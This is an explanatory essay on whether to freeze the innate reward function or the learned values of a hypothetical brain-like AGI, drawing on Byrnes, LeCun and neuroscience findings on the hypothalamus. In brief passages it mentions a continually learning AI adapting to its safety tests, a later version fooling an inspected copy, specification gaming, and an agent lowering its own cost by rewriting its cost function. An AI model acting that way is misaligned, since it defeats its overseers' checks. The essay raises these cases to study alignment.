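# Whether to freeze the innate reward circuitry or the learned values of a brain-like agent

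## The parts of a brain-like agent and what freezing its values would mean

A brain-like agent is a hypothetical AI that would learn and plan by the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, describes its algorithm as a "yet-to-be-invented" variation on model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a reward, a signal that scores how well things are going. A model-based learner also builds a model of how the world works and uses it to plan, whereas a simpler learner would just repeat whatever was rewarded before.

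A brain-like agent would keep learning for as long as it ran. Its makers would want its knowledge to grow, but they would probably also want its values to stay roughly as they set them. Several researchers have therefore asked whether one could freeze part of the agent and let the rest keep learning. They disagree about whether that part should be the built-in rule that assigns reward or the likes, dislikes and habits that the agent would learn under that rule.

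### Five components and a bakery

Suppose someone moves to a new town and, walking to work hungry, buys a cinnamon bun at the bakery on the corner.

An innate reward function is a hardwired rule that scores what is happening to the agent as good or bad. A hungry person doesn't have to learn to enjoy a bun, because this rule scores sugar and fat in the mouth as good, just as it scores a burnt tongue as bad. The rule contains nothing about bakeries. In animals it sits mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain and at its base. In an AI, programmers would write it. Byrnes (2026) describes a reward function "slot" in the source code where they could put whatever they liked. They could not leave it empty, though. Byrnes notes that if the game-playing program MuZero had a reward function that always returned zero, it would emit random outputs forever.

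Over the next weeks the newcomer learns that the bakery opens at seven, sells out of buns by nine and closes on Mondays. These facts belong to the world model, the learned and constantly updated account of how things are and what leads to what. They can change what the newcomer does without changing what the newcomer likes. Knowing that the bakery is closed, the newcomer will take another route on Mondays but enjoy the buns as much as before.

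The critic, also called the value function, is the learned component that estimates how much reward a situation or plan will bring. The shop sign meant nothing on the first morning, but after a few buns, seeing it or just thinking of going there gets a high estimate several minutes before any sugar arrives. The agent needs such estimates because it has to choose between plans now, and reward tends to come later. The estimates depend on credit assignment, the process that determines which concepts or actions gain or lose value after a reward. The first bun came with cinnamon, a friendly baker, a particular street and a break in the rain, and only some of these affected how good it tasted.

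By spring the newcomer is fond of the bakery itself, and would be upset to hear that it might lose its lease. That is a learned preference: a lasting pull towards or away from something the agent has a concept of, acquired by experience. Preferences can attach to nearly anything. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, imagines a person who hears someone they hugely admire declare that the moon is wonderful, and who becomes a devoted fan of the moon. It makes little sense to call the moon good, since it is neither an action one could take nor a state of affairs one could bring about, yet people feel this way about things all the time. Byrnes offers a simple model of how such a feeling spreads. A thought has parts, each part carries a value, and the value of the whole is roughly a weighted sum:

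V(thought) ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the value of one concept in the thought, and each w is the weight that concept gets, which depends on what the person is attending to. The thought of signing a petition to save the bakery is attractive because it includes the concept "the bakery". On this model, a preference is a large, durable v on one concept, so preferences are part of the critic. The distinction is still useful because an engineer might try to fix a single v and leave the rest of the critic free to learn.

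A year later, on a Monday, the newcomer turns left at the corner after a full breakfast and doesn't notice the mistake until they reach the closed shop. This is a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of what the result is currently worth. The world model correctly represented that the shop is closed on Mondays, and the critic would have given the detour a low estimate if it had been used.

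The critic, learned preferences and habits together make up the agent's learned values. The world model is learned too, but it counts as knowledge.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Steering Subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and includes the innate reward function. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless at first and become useful through experience. It holds the world model and all the learned values. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by another researcher who finds this picture persuasive, likens the steering part to a teacher inside the same brain as the learner. It calls the steering part "relatively static", with some capacity to rewire but far less than the cortex has. The essay also concedes that the theory's details are far from validated.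 According to Byrnes, neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, would probably accept most of the theory, while Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists would reject it because they think the cortex has inborn, specialized modules. An engineer could build an agent in these two parts whether or not the brain evolved that way.

### Why there is no finished version to check

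AI developers usually train a model, run safety tests on it and then release it. Stephanie Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that these tests evaluate a static model at release, so the results may not hold once the model starts to change. Running the tests repeatedly would take too many resources with present methods. It might also make them less reliable, because a system that keeps learning can adapt to its tests, especially when the results feed into the signal it learns from.

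Chan's examples involve a milder change, the further training of released models. Chan cites a finding that such training, even on harmless and widely used data, can weaken the safety behavior developers built in earlier. Those models are not brain-like agents, so this is evidence by analogy, but it suggests that later learning can disturb earlier training without anyone intending it.

A brain-like agent would face the problem in a purer form, because its training would never end. It would revise its world model whenever it met facts that did not fit together, using the same process in its first week in the laboratory and its third year at work. An inspector could examine the agent on any given day, but the findings might not hold for later versions. One could store a copy of the inspected agent and let it veto what the later version does. But the copy would know less, so the later version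 might fool it, and if the later version had changed for the better, the copy would hold it back. Switching off all learning after the inspection would solve the problem, but it would severely limit what the agent could do. The closest human case is a person who can no longer form lasting memories, and few people would give such a person a long and unfamiliar project.

The remaining option is to stop some of the learning. Chan's list of open problems includes how to know what to keep constant and what to update as circumstances and objectives change.

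### Freezing and drift

Freezing a component means preventing it from changing any further while the rest of the agent goes on learning. Programmers would freeze a learned component by setting its learning rate to zero. A hand-written rule stays frozen as long as nobody, including the agent, rewrites it.

A frozen reward rule can still produce different rewards at different times. The third bun of the morning is less rewarding than the first because the eater is less hungry, but the rule relating food and hunger to reward is the same. Byrnes (2026) makes the general point with a video game, which tracks a player's health and inventory without learning anything. Evidence that activity in the hypothalamus varies with an animal's state therefore does not show that the animal's reward function has changed.

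Drift is any change in the learned values, good or bad, while the innate reward function stays the same. If the bakery changes hands and the buns get worse, the newcomer's estimate of a visit's value will fall, as a sensible learner's should. If the buns stay the same but the newcomer slowly comes to care less about the bread than about being seen there by the right colleagues, that is also drift, and a friend who remembered the first spring might think something had gone wrong. The same learning process produces both kinds of change, so a designer who blocks it to prevent the second also blocks the first.

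### Three tests of a clean separation

It would make sense to freeze one value component and leave the others alone only if the component comes apart cleanly from everything else. Three questions help to settle whether it does:

1. Can engineers find it without decoding what the agent has learned?
2. Can they fix it without stopping the growth of knowledge?
3. Does it keep the same meaning once they have fixed it?

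Programmers know where to find a rule they wrote, but a learned concept is somewhere in a huge world model whose entries carry no labels. Byrnes (2026) gives several reasons to expect trouble in reading such a model. Some entries may resist description, like the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. Studying a single entry closely is no help if there are millions. The contents would also keep changing as the agent learned, so the analysis would go out of date, and a company that kept pausing its agent to redo it might lose out to a more careless competitor. Researchers could also identify the wrong concept. Byrnes (2023) suggests locating the concept "human flourishing" by recording which parts of the agent's network become active when someone in a video speaks those words, but admits that this might pick out "person saying the words 'human flourishing'"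 instead. Byrnes proposes checking what the candidate connects to and when it activates, which amounts to decoding learned content.

Freezing an agent's learned values could slow its learning of facts, even if nobody touches its world model. An agent can learn a fact without coming to value anything new, but it also uses its values to get things done. Byrnes (2023) considers an agent that values only human flourishing, and asks whether it would recharge its battery. An all-knowing agent would, because it could work out each time that a charged battery serves its goal. A real agent probably needs to value some useful steps directly, so that it does not have to work out their usefulness every time. If so, an agent with a completely frozen critic could learn that a new tool exists and what it does, yet be motivated to use it only when it had reasoned all the way back to something it already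 valued. Looking things up and trying things out are also useful steps, so the agent could have the same problem with them.

Meaning is the hardest of the three. If a chain buys the bakery, keeps the name and sign, and replaces the baker with premade dough, the baker might set up a stall across town. The newcomer's fondness for "the bakery" is frozen at its old strength, but that strength doesn't determine whether the fondness now applies to the shop or to the baker. The old concept covered both because they had always gone together, so something else in the agent will have to decide. This is the problem of concept extrapolation, which means deciding how a valued concept applies to situations, or to a new picture of the world, for which it was not formed. Byrnes (2023) offers no solution beyond hoping for the best.

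An inborn taste for sugar seems to escape this difficulty, because receptors on the tongue do not depend on what the agent believes. Whether a whole reward function escapes it depends on what the function takes as input. The reward for a situation x can be written as R(f(x)), where f turns the raw situation into a description and R scores that description. Freezing R fixes the score of every situation permanently if f is also hardwired. But if f is part of the learned world model, the score for the same situation can change whenever the agent learns something, even though R has not changed.

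A component could pass all three tests and still be bad to freeze. For example, a fixed rule that rewards sweetness also fully rewards saccharin. This is a small case of specification gaming, which means scoring well on a reward function in a way its designer did not want.

### The main answers

The computer scientist Yann LeCun would freeze the innate part. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an "intrinsic cost" that is "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)", alongside a trainable critic. The intrinsic cost is a penalty, where Byrnes has a reward. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), changes in the critic represent the influence of culture, norms and other people.

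Byrnes's 2023 plan is to shape the agent's learned values by finding the concept of human flourishing in its world model and giving that concept a very high value. Byrnes later made explicit that the plan also involves keeping that value from fading. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had proposed something similar in 2022. By 2025 Byrnes had grown more pessimistic about the plan and was considering a compromise that would block only some updates to an agent's desires, in some situations, because Byrnes thought stopping all updates at a set time was too crude.

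Others doubt that the innate and learned parts can be separated so cleanly. Evolutionary psychologists who believe in inborn modules would class as innate some of what Byrnes calls learned. Even in Byrnes's own theory, as the Asterisk essay explains it, the innate steering part computes its reward signals partly from the outputs of learned predictors. An engineer who froze only the steering part would therefore leave some of what determines the reward free to change.

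## The innate reward circuitry and the case that it can be separated

The main argument for treating the innate reward function as a separate part is about what genes can and cannot specify. It matters first for whether engineers could find that part without decoding what the agent has learned.

### What a genome can connect to what

Imagine someone who lies awake worrying about a debt. Some pattern of activity in the person's cortex represents the debt, and the thought of it is unpleasant. If a dislike of owing things had helped our ancestors survive, one might expect evolution to have produced a simple mechanism for it: a connection, built on genetic instructions, from the neurons that represent debt to the circuits that make a thought unpleasant. Byrnes argues that genes could not build such a connection. The argument has four steps:

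1. The cortex learns its own codes. Which neurons come to represent debt depends on a person's experience and on chance details of wiring, so they differ from one person to the next. Some people never form the concept at all.
2. The genome is complete at conception. It contains no record of which neurons will represent debt thirty years later.
3. Genetic instructions therefore cannot build a circuit that takes "this person is thinking about debt" as a direct input. The same goes for "friend" or "soy sauce".
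4. They can build circuits that take input from places that are the same in nearly everybody, such as the taste receptors, the retina or the blood.

An innate rule can directly score sugar on the tongue, but not debt. The sugar rule evolved without reference to learned concepts, and an engineer could write a similar rule, or hold it constant, without referring to them either.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes a related argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose programmers want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn an ordinary concept of a tree. Before training, they can't write code that looks inside the network and counts the trees the AI believes exist, because they don't know how the network will encode them. Turner argues that the genome has the same problem with the human brain. It could specify a detector for cute faces that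 takes its input from cells in the retina, but not a detector for thoughts of death, of one's family, or of cheating on a partner.

Turner doubts that learned concepts end up in similar enough places in everyone for a genetically specified circuit to find them. People born blind develop dramatically different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the place where sighted people's brains represent the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

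A commenter on Turner's essay objected that the older parts of the brain get access to learned concepts by another route. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, and those signals track the older circuits. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear, which ties the learned concept to the innate reaction without a prewired connection. Turner granted that the genome might have more access than assumed in the essay but knew of no good evidence that it reaches abstract concepts. If the commenter is right, learned concepts can trigger innate reactions, but the cortex has to learn the connection, so an engineer could still locate the innate circuits without a map of the concepts.

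The genome argument applies only to rules fixed before learning starts. Evolution cannot give an adult a new rule about the neurons that have come to represent debt, but programmers could pause an AI agent, search for a concept and write a new rule about it. That rule would depend on decoded content, so it would fail the first test. The argument also does not rule out the learned predictors that, in Byrnes's theory, help to determine the reward.

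Another reason to think engineers could handle the innate part separately is that its code may be short enough for a team to read. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* (2022) guesses that describing the brain's hardwired reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. The commenter points out that people have around 25,000 genes but about 100 trillion synapses. *Book review*, a discussion of a book on the hypothalamus, gives a similar estimate, with low confidence, of a few thousand lines for the hypothalamus alone. Nobody has written this code, so the line counts are only guesses.

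### Separate senses for innate reactions

If innate circuits cannot use the concepts in the cortex, they need some other way to detect what is going on, and animals do seem to have one. A mouse sees with both its visual cortex and its superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. An expanding dark shape overhead often means a bird is diving, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The visual cortex may well learn to recognize the same shapes, but that might take a while, and the genome could not specify in advance which cells would do it.

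Other senses have the same arrangement. Taste has both a gustatory cortex and a gustatory nucleus in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Smell signals go to the piriform cortex and the amygdala, and a small, little-known pathway seems to carry them to the hardwired circuits as well. Even in fruit flies, odor signals go to both the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations, and the lateral horn.

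The neuroscientist David Linden cites the two sensory systems in *The Accidental Mind* as an example of clumsy design. Byrnes thinks an engineer would deliberately build both, because one has to be flexible and the other has to produce outputs that mean the same thing from birth. As Asterisk explains, the superior colliculus can drive innate behavior and contribute to a reward signal. It can react to a face before the cortex has learned to recognize faces.

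The superior colliculus is a largely hardwired f in the reward R(f(x)). Such an f covers only what its sensors can detect, so it can handle a looming shape or a bitter taste much more easily than disgrace in front of one's colleagues.

### What the cell atlases found

In 2023 several teams published atlases of the entire mouse brain that sort its cells into types by which genes are active in them. For one atlas, Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. Most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, so one might expect most types to be there too.

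They are not. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, review the atlases and report that the greatest variety is in deep structures, including the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types with modest local variations. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern as two power laws. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T the number of cell types, then

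T ≈ c · Nᵃ

where c is a constant. For the regions that learn, the exponent a is below one, so adding neurons adds few new types. For the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum it is above one, and the number of types rises faster than the number of neurons.

Chen and Macosko attribute this to the jobs the regions do. A general-purpose learning algorithm can run on many copies of the same hardware, and what a patch of cortex ends up doing depends mostly on its inputs and training. This would also explain how the human line could double the size of its cortex, compared with chimpanzees, in only six million years. Innate reactions have less in common. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to work in the right order, and the circuit controlling it has to account for breathing and for what is in the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to "business logic", the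 part of a program that handles tax rules and other arbitrary requirements one by one.

This is what one would expect if evolution had put its detailed specifications in the hypothalamus and brainstem and a learning algorithm in the cortex. But it is weaker evidence about reward than it may look, because many of those specialized cells keep an animal breathing or swallowing and may have nothing to do with scoring anything as good or bad. The number of cell types therefore doesn't measure the reward function. The contrast is also less tidy than one would expect from the theory. Yao and colleagues found that the lower part of the brain has more cell types but that they are more closely related, while the upper part has fewer, more distinct types.

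The framework also isn't independent support for Byrnes's theory, since Chen and Macosko thank him for "the inspiration for the subsystem concept" and for help during the writing. The atlas data do not depend on that concept, and someone who rejects it would still have to explain why the hypothalamus has so many kinds of cell.

### Switching a drive on

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers activate one group of cells and watch what the animal does. Chen and Macosko list rodent studies of this kind for thirst, itch, nausea, the feeling of suffocation, and social isolation.

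Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker did the thirst experiment in 2015 on the subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus that monitors the blood. They made one group of its cells sensitive to light. When they switched on a laser, mice that had already drunk their fill immediately began drinking again, and they stopped when the laser was switched off. The mice wanted water specifically, not just any liquid. Activating a second group of cells in the same structure made thirsty mice stop drinking.

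This could be only a reflex, whereas a reward function should also affect what an animal learns. Nicholas Betley and colleagues tested for such learning in the same year, using AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that become active when a mouse is short of food. If the researchers activated these cells while a mouse was in a certain place or tasting a certain flavor, the mouse later avoided that place or flavor. If they silenced the cells in a hungry mouse, it came to prefer the place or flavor paired with the silencing. The flavors provided no extra food, so the mice seem to have learned from the relief itself. Activating thirst cells also taught mice to avoid things.

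This second experiment is more useful to someone who wants to freeze a reward function. A small, identifiable group of cells supplied the score, and the learned preference changed while their function stayed the same. The researchers did not need to know how the mouse's cortex represented the flavor.

Both experiments show that activating certain cells artificially is enough to produce a drive, but neither shows what normally activates them. For thirst the answer is fairly simple, because the state of the blood is a physical quantity that a sensor can detect. Loneliness is harder to explain, because something has to detect whether there is company. The human cases are harder still. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt shame or despair when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases suggest that such feelings have an innate component, but the patients were adults who had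 spent a lifetime learning what is shameful, and the cases don't show that the hypothalamus contains any of that knowledge.

### A fixed score and growing knowledge

The evidence so far is about finding the reward function. Engineers would also have to be able to freeze it without stopping the agent from gaining knowledge.

The chess program AlphaZero shows that this is possible in principle. It receives +1 for a win and –1 for a loss, and Chen and Macosko point out that it developed all its superhuman strategy under this fixed rule. Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules of the game settle who has won and nothing the program learns can alter them.

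The brain may work in a similar way. Leopold and Averbeck (2022), in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, describe the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, as a student that gradually becomes the master. A newborn mammal has a few drives and a few inborn biases about what to attend to. These lead it to act, and the resulting experiences train the rest of its brain. Suckling, for example, provides milk but also teaches the newborn its mother's smell and starts a social relationship. According to Leopold and Averbeck, the hypothalamus also gives feedback through the dopamine system when an action has satisfied a need.

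Faces are the most detailed example. Newborn primates look at faces almost from birth, possibly because circuits in the superior colliculus direct their attention. In adult macaques, some cells there respond to face-like patterns very quickly. The cortex has patches specialized for faces. Genes seem to set the location of these patches, but the patches work normally only after the animal has had experience with faces. A crude innate bias can therefore lead to a detailed ability that genes don't specify.

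Leopold and Averbeck present this as a proposal and cite existing findings to support it. They did not hold the hypothalamus constant and measure what an animal could still learn. Their account makes it plausible that mostly fixed reward circuitry is enough for open-ended learning, provided that it rewards the right things. In their account, though, the trained circuits take over more and more of the adult's behavior and can override the innate drives, which is a problem for anyone hoping to control an agent by fixing its reward circuitry.

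A designer might not want the reward for curiosity to stay fixed. Byrnes expects that a brain-like agent would need an innate curiosity drive early on, or it would never learn enough to be useful. Later it could do without one, because it would have learned that finding things out helps it achieve other goals. A designer who froze the reward function at the start would have to choose a strength of curiosity that suits the agent both early and late in its learning, or write a rule that reduces it over time. A reward function with such a rule would still count as frozen, but the designer would have to get the rule right beforehand.

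### LeCun's immutable cost

LeCun set out the engineering version of this idea in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The agent in that paper looks for actions whose predicted results have a low cost. The total cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which includes counterparts of pain and hunger, and TC is the trainable critic's prediction of future intrinsic cost. For example, if a robot's intrinsic cost rises when its battery is nearly empty, the critic can learn to assign a cost to being far from a charger while the battery is still half full.

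LeCun makes the intrinsic cost immutable to prevent the agent's behavior from collapsing or drifting uncontrollably towards something bad. An agent that could train its own intrinsic cost could easily lower it by changing the cost function rather than the world. Training a critic is less dangerous because its predictions can be checked against the intrinsic cost that the agent later incurs.

The design passes the first two tests, since programmers write the intrinsic cost and the world model and critic can keep learning. But two details make "immutable" a little weaker than it sounds. Each part is a weighted sum of several terms, and the configurator module can adjust the weights so that the agent concentrates on different goals at different times. The state s also comes from a perception module that is itself trained, so the meaning of the fixed cost's inputs may change.

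LeCun's later practical work has not tested the proposal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which LeCun co-authored, learns a world model from video and uses it to plan the movements of a robot arm. It chooses actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. The person who supplies the picture sets the objective for each task, so the system has no lasting drives that could drift and no critic trained on them. It shows that planning with a learned world model can work, but it provides no evidence that a permanent intrinsic cost keeps a lifelong learner stable.

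### Does the cortex start out empty?

Everything so far assumes that the innate values are in one place. That assumption depends on the claim that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, which many researchers reject.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes claims only that the cortex starts without useful content. It can still have innate learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as different learning rates in different places. Byrnes compares it to a blank flash drive, which is carefully engineered but has nothing on it to read. Byrnes estimates that the parts that learn from scratch make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume.

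Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence:

- **Newborns.** If the cortex starts out useless, something else must control what newborns do. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. Infant rats also appear to suckle normally after surgeons have removed the cortex.
- **Uniformity.** Different areas of the cortex handle vision, language and planning, yet they look much alike. That makes sense if they run similar learning algorithms on different inputs. It is hard to explain if each area comes with its own built-in knowledge.
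- **Random wiring.** The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny granule cells, which seem to mix their inputs in locally random combinations. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is probably too little to specify each connection. If the connections are random, whatever reads them has to learn what they mean.

The newborn evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue or stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights. A baby may also have started learning in the womb. Byrnes puts the most weight on how well years of explaining psychological facts under this assumption have gone. That is a reason for Byrnes to continue, but it should persuade outsiders only a little, since people with rival theories tend to feel the same way about theirs.

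Evolutionary psychologists are the best-known opponents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that only peripheral systems such as vision are modular, which roughly means specialized and able to work on their own. *Modularity in Cognition* describes how evolutionary psychologists later proposed that many or most of the mind's systems might be modular, including those for judgment and decision making. If some of these modules are innate and in the cortex, they could contain values, such as an inborn aversion to cheats, as well as skills.

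Research on how circuits form poses a newer challenge. In Harvard's *Innate or Earned?*, Dániel Barabási summarizes a 2025 paper he wrote with Florian Engert and André Ferreira Castro. They raised zebrafish larvae under anesthesia to keep their brains inactive during development. Once the anesthetic washed out, the fish performed visually guided behaviors at near-normal levels. Barabási and colleagues conclude that genes specify most circuits, that learning something truly new is rare though powerful, and that most ongoing change in the brain only keeps existing circuits calibrated. They say the AI idea of learning from scratch has led people to think otherwise, and that evolution has "pre-trained" much of our circuitry.

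The zebrafish result doesn't settle the question about the cortex. Byrnes also thinks that many behaviors are innate, such as a mouse's reaction to a diving bird, and assigns them to the brainstem. In fish, most visual fibers go to the optic tectum, the counterpart of the superior colliculus, so both sides could have predicted a hardwired visual reaction in a zebrafish. Byrnes complains more generally that people who debate learning and innateness tend to treat the whole brain as a single system. It would be much harder for Byrnes to explain a mammal's cortex that developed without activity and still contained working, useful content.

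The evidence from the mammalian cortex so far looks more like innate layout. *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* (Barker, 2026) describes a study in which two competing genetic programs divide the cortex between sensory areas and association areas, which serve higher thinking. Mice that lacked certain genes lost sensorimotor territory and gained association cortex. In human infants, a Stanford team found that the wiring of areas that later recognize categories such as faces is organized from birth. Kubota, one of the researchers, said this wiring is "not so tied to the category itself". The face patches that Leopold and Averbeck describe fit the same pattern, because their location is preset but their function needs experience. Byrnes's theory allows for all of these findings.

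A fair objection to this framing is that wiring, spontaneous activity and learning overlap as a brain develops. For example, waves of activity cross the retina before the eyes open and help to organize the visual cortex. One neuroscientist therefore asked Byrnes when the brain is supposed to be "initialized". Byrnes asked in return whether a program that did the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. For a brain-like AI, Byrnes's question is the relevant one. The neuroscientist accepted that such a program might work but still doubted that the brain is built that way.

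### If some values were innate to the cortex

If evolutionary psychologists are right and people have an innate aversion to cheats somewhere in the cortex, the effect on the plan to freeze the innate part would depend on how the cortex encodes that aversion.

The aversion to cheats might be a fixed module outside the hypothalamus and brainstem, in the same place in everyone and unchanged by learning. The innate values would then still be separable in principle, but they would be in more than one place, and someone copying the human design would have to find and freeze them all. A person who tried to build humanlike morality into an AI by copying only the hypothalamus and brainstem might leave out the aversion to cheats without noticing.

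The idea of evolutionary pretraining is more troublesome. The aversion would be a starting value in a network that keeps learning, much as a pretrained AI model has tendencies before its next round of training. It would be innate, but experience could weaken or reverse it. Freezing the reward function would not protect the aversion unless the reward function also supported it. To freeze the aversion directly, an engineer would have to find it among everything else the network represents, which is the decoding that the first test was meant to avoid.

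Turner points out that the genome argument does not require a cortex that learns from scratch. Even if the cortex starts with some content, genes still can't refer to concepts that people acquire later. Nobody is born with a concept of a mortgage or a professional reputation, so an innate rule could not refer to either directly.

AI designers also have a choice that evolution may not have had. They could ensure the separation by starting the learning part from random settings and putting every built-in value into the reward function. But they might be tempted to save time by starting from a network already trained on human writing or behavior. That network would already have likes and dislikes, or at least tendencies that act like them, and the frozen reward function would contain no record of them.

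## Whether the innate reward signal stays the same within a lifetime

The third test of a clean separation is whether the innate reward function keeps its meaning after an engineer has found and frozen it. A bun can harmlessly score lower when the eater is full, but its score can also change if experience alters the function's internal settings or if some of the function's inputs come from parts of the agent that learn.

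### Reward as a fall in distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formula for rewards that depend on the body's needs. Homeostasis means keeping quantities such as blood sugar and temperature within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, its ideal level, and the drive D measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

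r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the state of the body beforehand, and K is the change that the outcome makes to it.

In a simple example, energy is the only quantity, its set point is 10, and D is the plain distance from that set point. A 3-unit meal eaten at level 4 raises energy to 7. The distance falls from 6 to 3, so the reward is +3. The same meal eaten at level 9 raises energy past the set point to 12. The distance rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1.

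Plain distance is a bit too simple, because the meal would also bring +3 at level 2, and food ought to be worth more to a starving animal. Keramati and Gutkin's full definition of the drive deals with this:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of one quantity and each h* is its set point. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance from its set point, and the meal gives a reward of 39 at level 2, 27 at level 4 and −3 at level 9. A second unmet need lowers the reward from meeting the first. If the eater at level 4 is equally far from the set point for water, the same meal gives only about 14. This fits experiments in which hunger reduced sexual behavior and a lack of calcium reduced animals' appetite for phosphorus.

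A rule like this rewards movement toward the same bodily state as long as the set points stay where they are, even though its output goes up and down. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an agent discounts later rewards, the behavior that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points over time, with later deviations discounted in the same way. But if the energy set point moves from 10 to 14, the meal at level 9 reduces the plain distance from 5 to 2, so its reward changes from −1 to +3, although the formula is the same.

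Other researchers have since taken up the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies it to dopamine signals that vary with an animal's need for salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses this kind of reward for artificial agents. Byrnes is skeptical about giving such drives to a powerful AI. A robot that wanted to do what its supervisor asked would recharge its battery in order to do so, and Byrnes would prefer that to a separate hunger for electricity. Without that hunger, the reward function would have no hunger set point to worry about, but it would probably have other settings.

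### Settings that change with experience

In animals, some settings of the innate reward signal change within a lifetime. Chen and Macosko list puberty, body fat and social dominance as triggers that change the relative strengths of innate drives, and with them an animal's priorities. For body fat, they cite research on leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that can rapidly rewire feeding circuits in the hypothalamus. Byrnes adds a probable case, in which animals that have repeatedly run short of salt seem to start eating extra as a precaution.

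The most detailed evidence is on fighting. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in an innate social behavior is mediated by hypothalamic LTP*, Stagkourakis, Spigolon and colleagues (2020) put an intruder into the cage of each of 138 male mice on five days in a row. About three quarters of the 138 became aggressive. Their fighting increased over the first few days and leveled off on the fourth and fifth. At the last test, three months later, they were still more aggressive than before these encounters.

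The researchers traced part of the change to a group of cells in the hypothalamus that can set off an attack even in a mouse with no social experience. After the fights, these cells had a stronger connection from a region next to the amygdala. It had strengthened through long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists more often study in the hippocampus. Strengthening the connection artificially with light increased the training's effect on behavior, and weakening it reduced the effect. The mice that had not become aggressive had less testosterone, and giving them the hormone restored both the strengthening of the connection and the response to training.

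This is good evidence that experience can change an innate circuit and that the change affects behavior. The change is probably not the whole explanation, since according to Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression*, the training probably alters several places in the brain. The evidence is also weaker about reward than about behavior, because the researchers measured attacks, and a mouse could attack more readily without finding fights more rewarding.

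Later studies suggest that experiences other than winning fights also have this effect. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* (2025) describes earlier findings that traumatic stress strengthens connections from the amygdala to this part of the hypothalamus. It also reports new findings that watching familiar mice fight can make an observer more aggressive, but researchers don't yet know whether watching strengthens the same connections.

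Some changes in the same area look less like one connection getting stronger. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, a 2017 review, the cells of an inexperienced male respond similarly to males and females, but the two responses diverge after brief sexual experience. In another experiment, mice learned to poke their noses into a port for a chance to attack. The cells hardly responded to the poking at first, but once the mice had learned the task, activity rose before, during and after each poke.

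Genes could not have specified a response to a laboratory nose port, so either the hypothalamic cells had learned something about the port, or they were now receiving a signal from a part of the brain that had.

### A harder case in the lateral hypothalamus

The lateral hypothalamus, which researchers associate with feeding and reward, is ambiguous in the same way. Sharpe and colleagues (2021), in *Past experience shapes the neural circuits recruited for future learning*, tested whether one class of inhibitory neurons there is necessary for learning to fear a cue. They used light to silence these neurons in rats while a tone or a lamp signaled a coming mild shock, but not during the shock itself.

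Silencing the neurons made no difference in rats with no earlier training. But rats that had previously learned that a tone meant a sugar pellet were slower to fear the new cue when the neurons were silenced, and they were still less afraid of it in a later test with the neurons working normally. This suggests that silencing disrupted learning, since a temporary effect on how the rats showed their fear would have worn off by then.

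A third experiment tested whether the learning about food mattered. Twenty-four rats saw the same light in the same box, but only half of them got food after it. Later, silencing the neurons impaired fear learning about the tone only in the rats that had learned to connect the light with food. In a fourth experiment, the researchers silenced the neurons while rats learned that one cue went with another, with no reward present. These rats learned better than usual, whether or not they had been trained with rewards before. So these neurons normally seem to hold back learning about cues that don't lead to anything the animal cares about.

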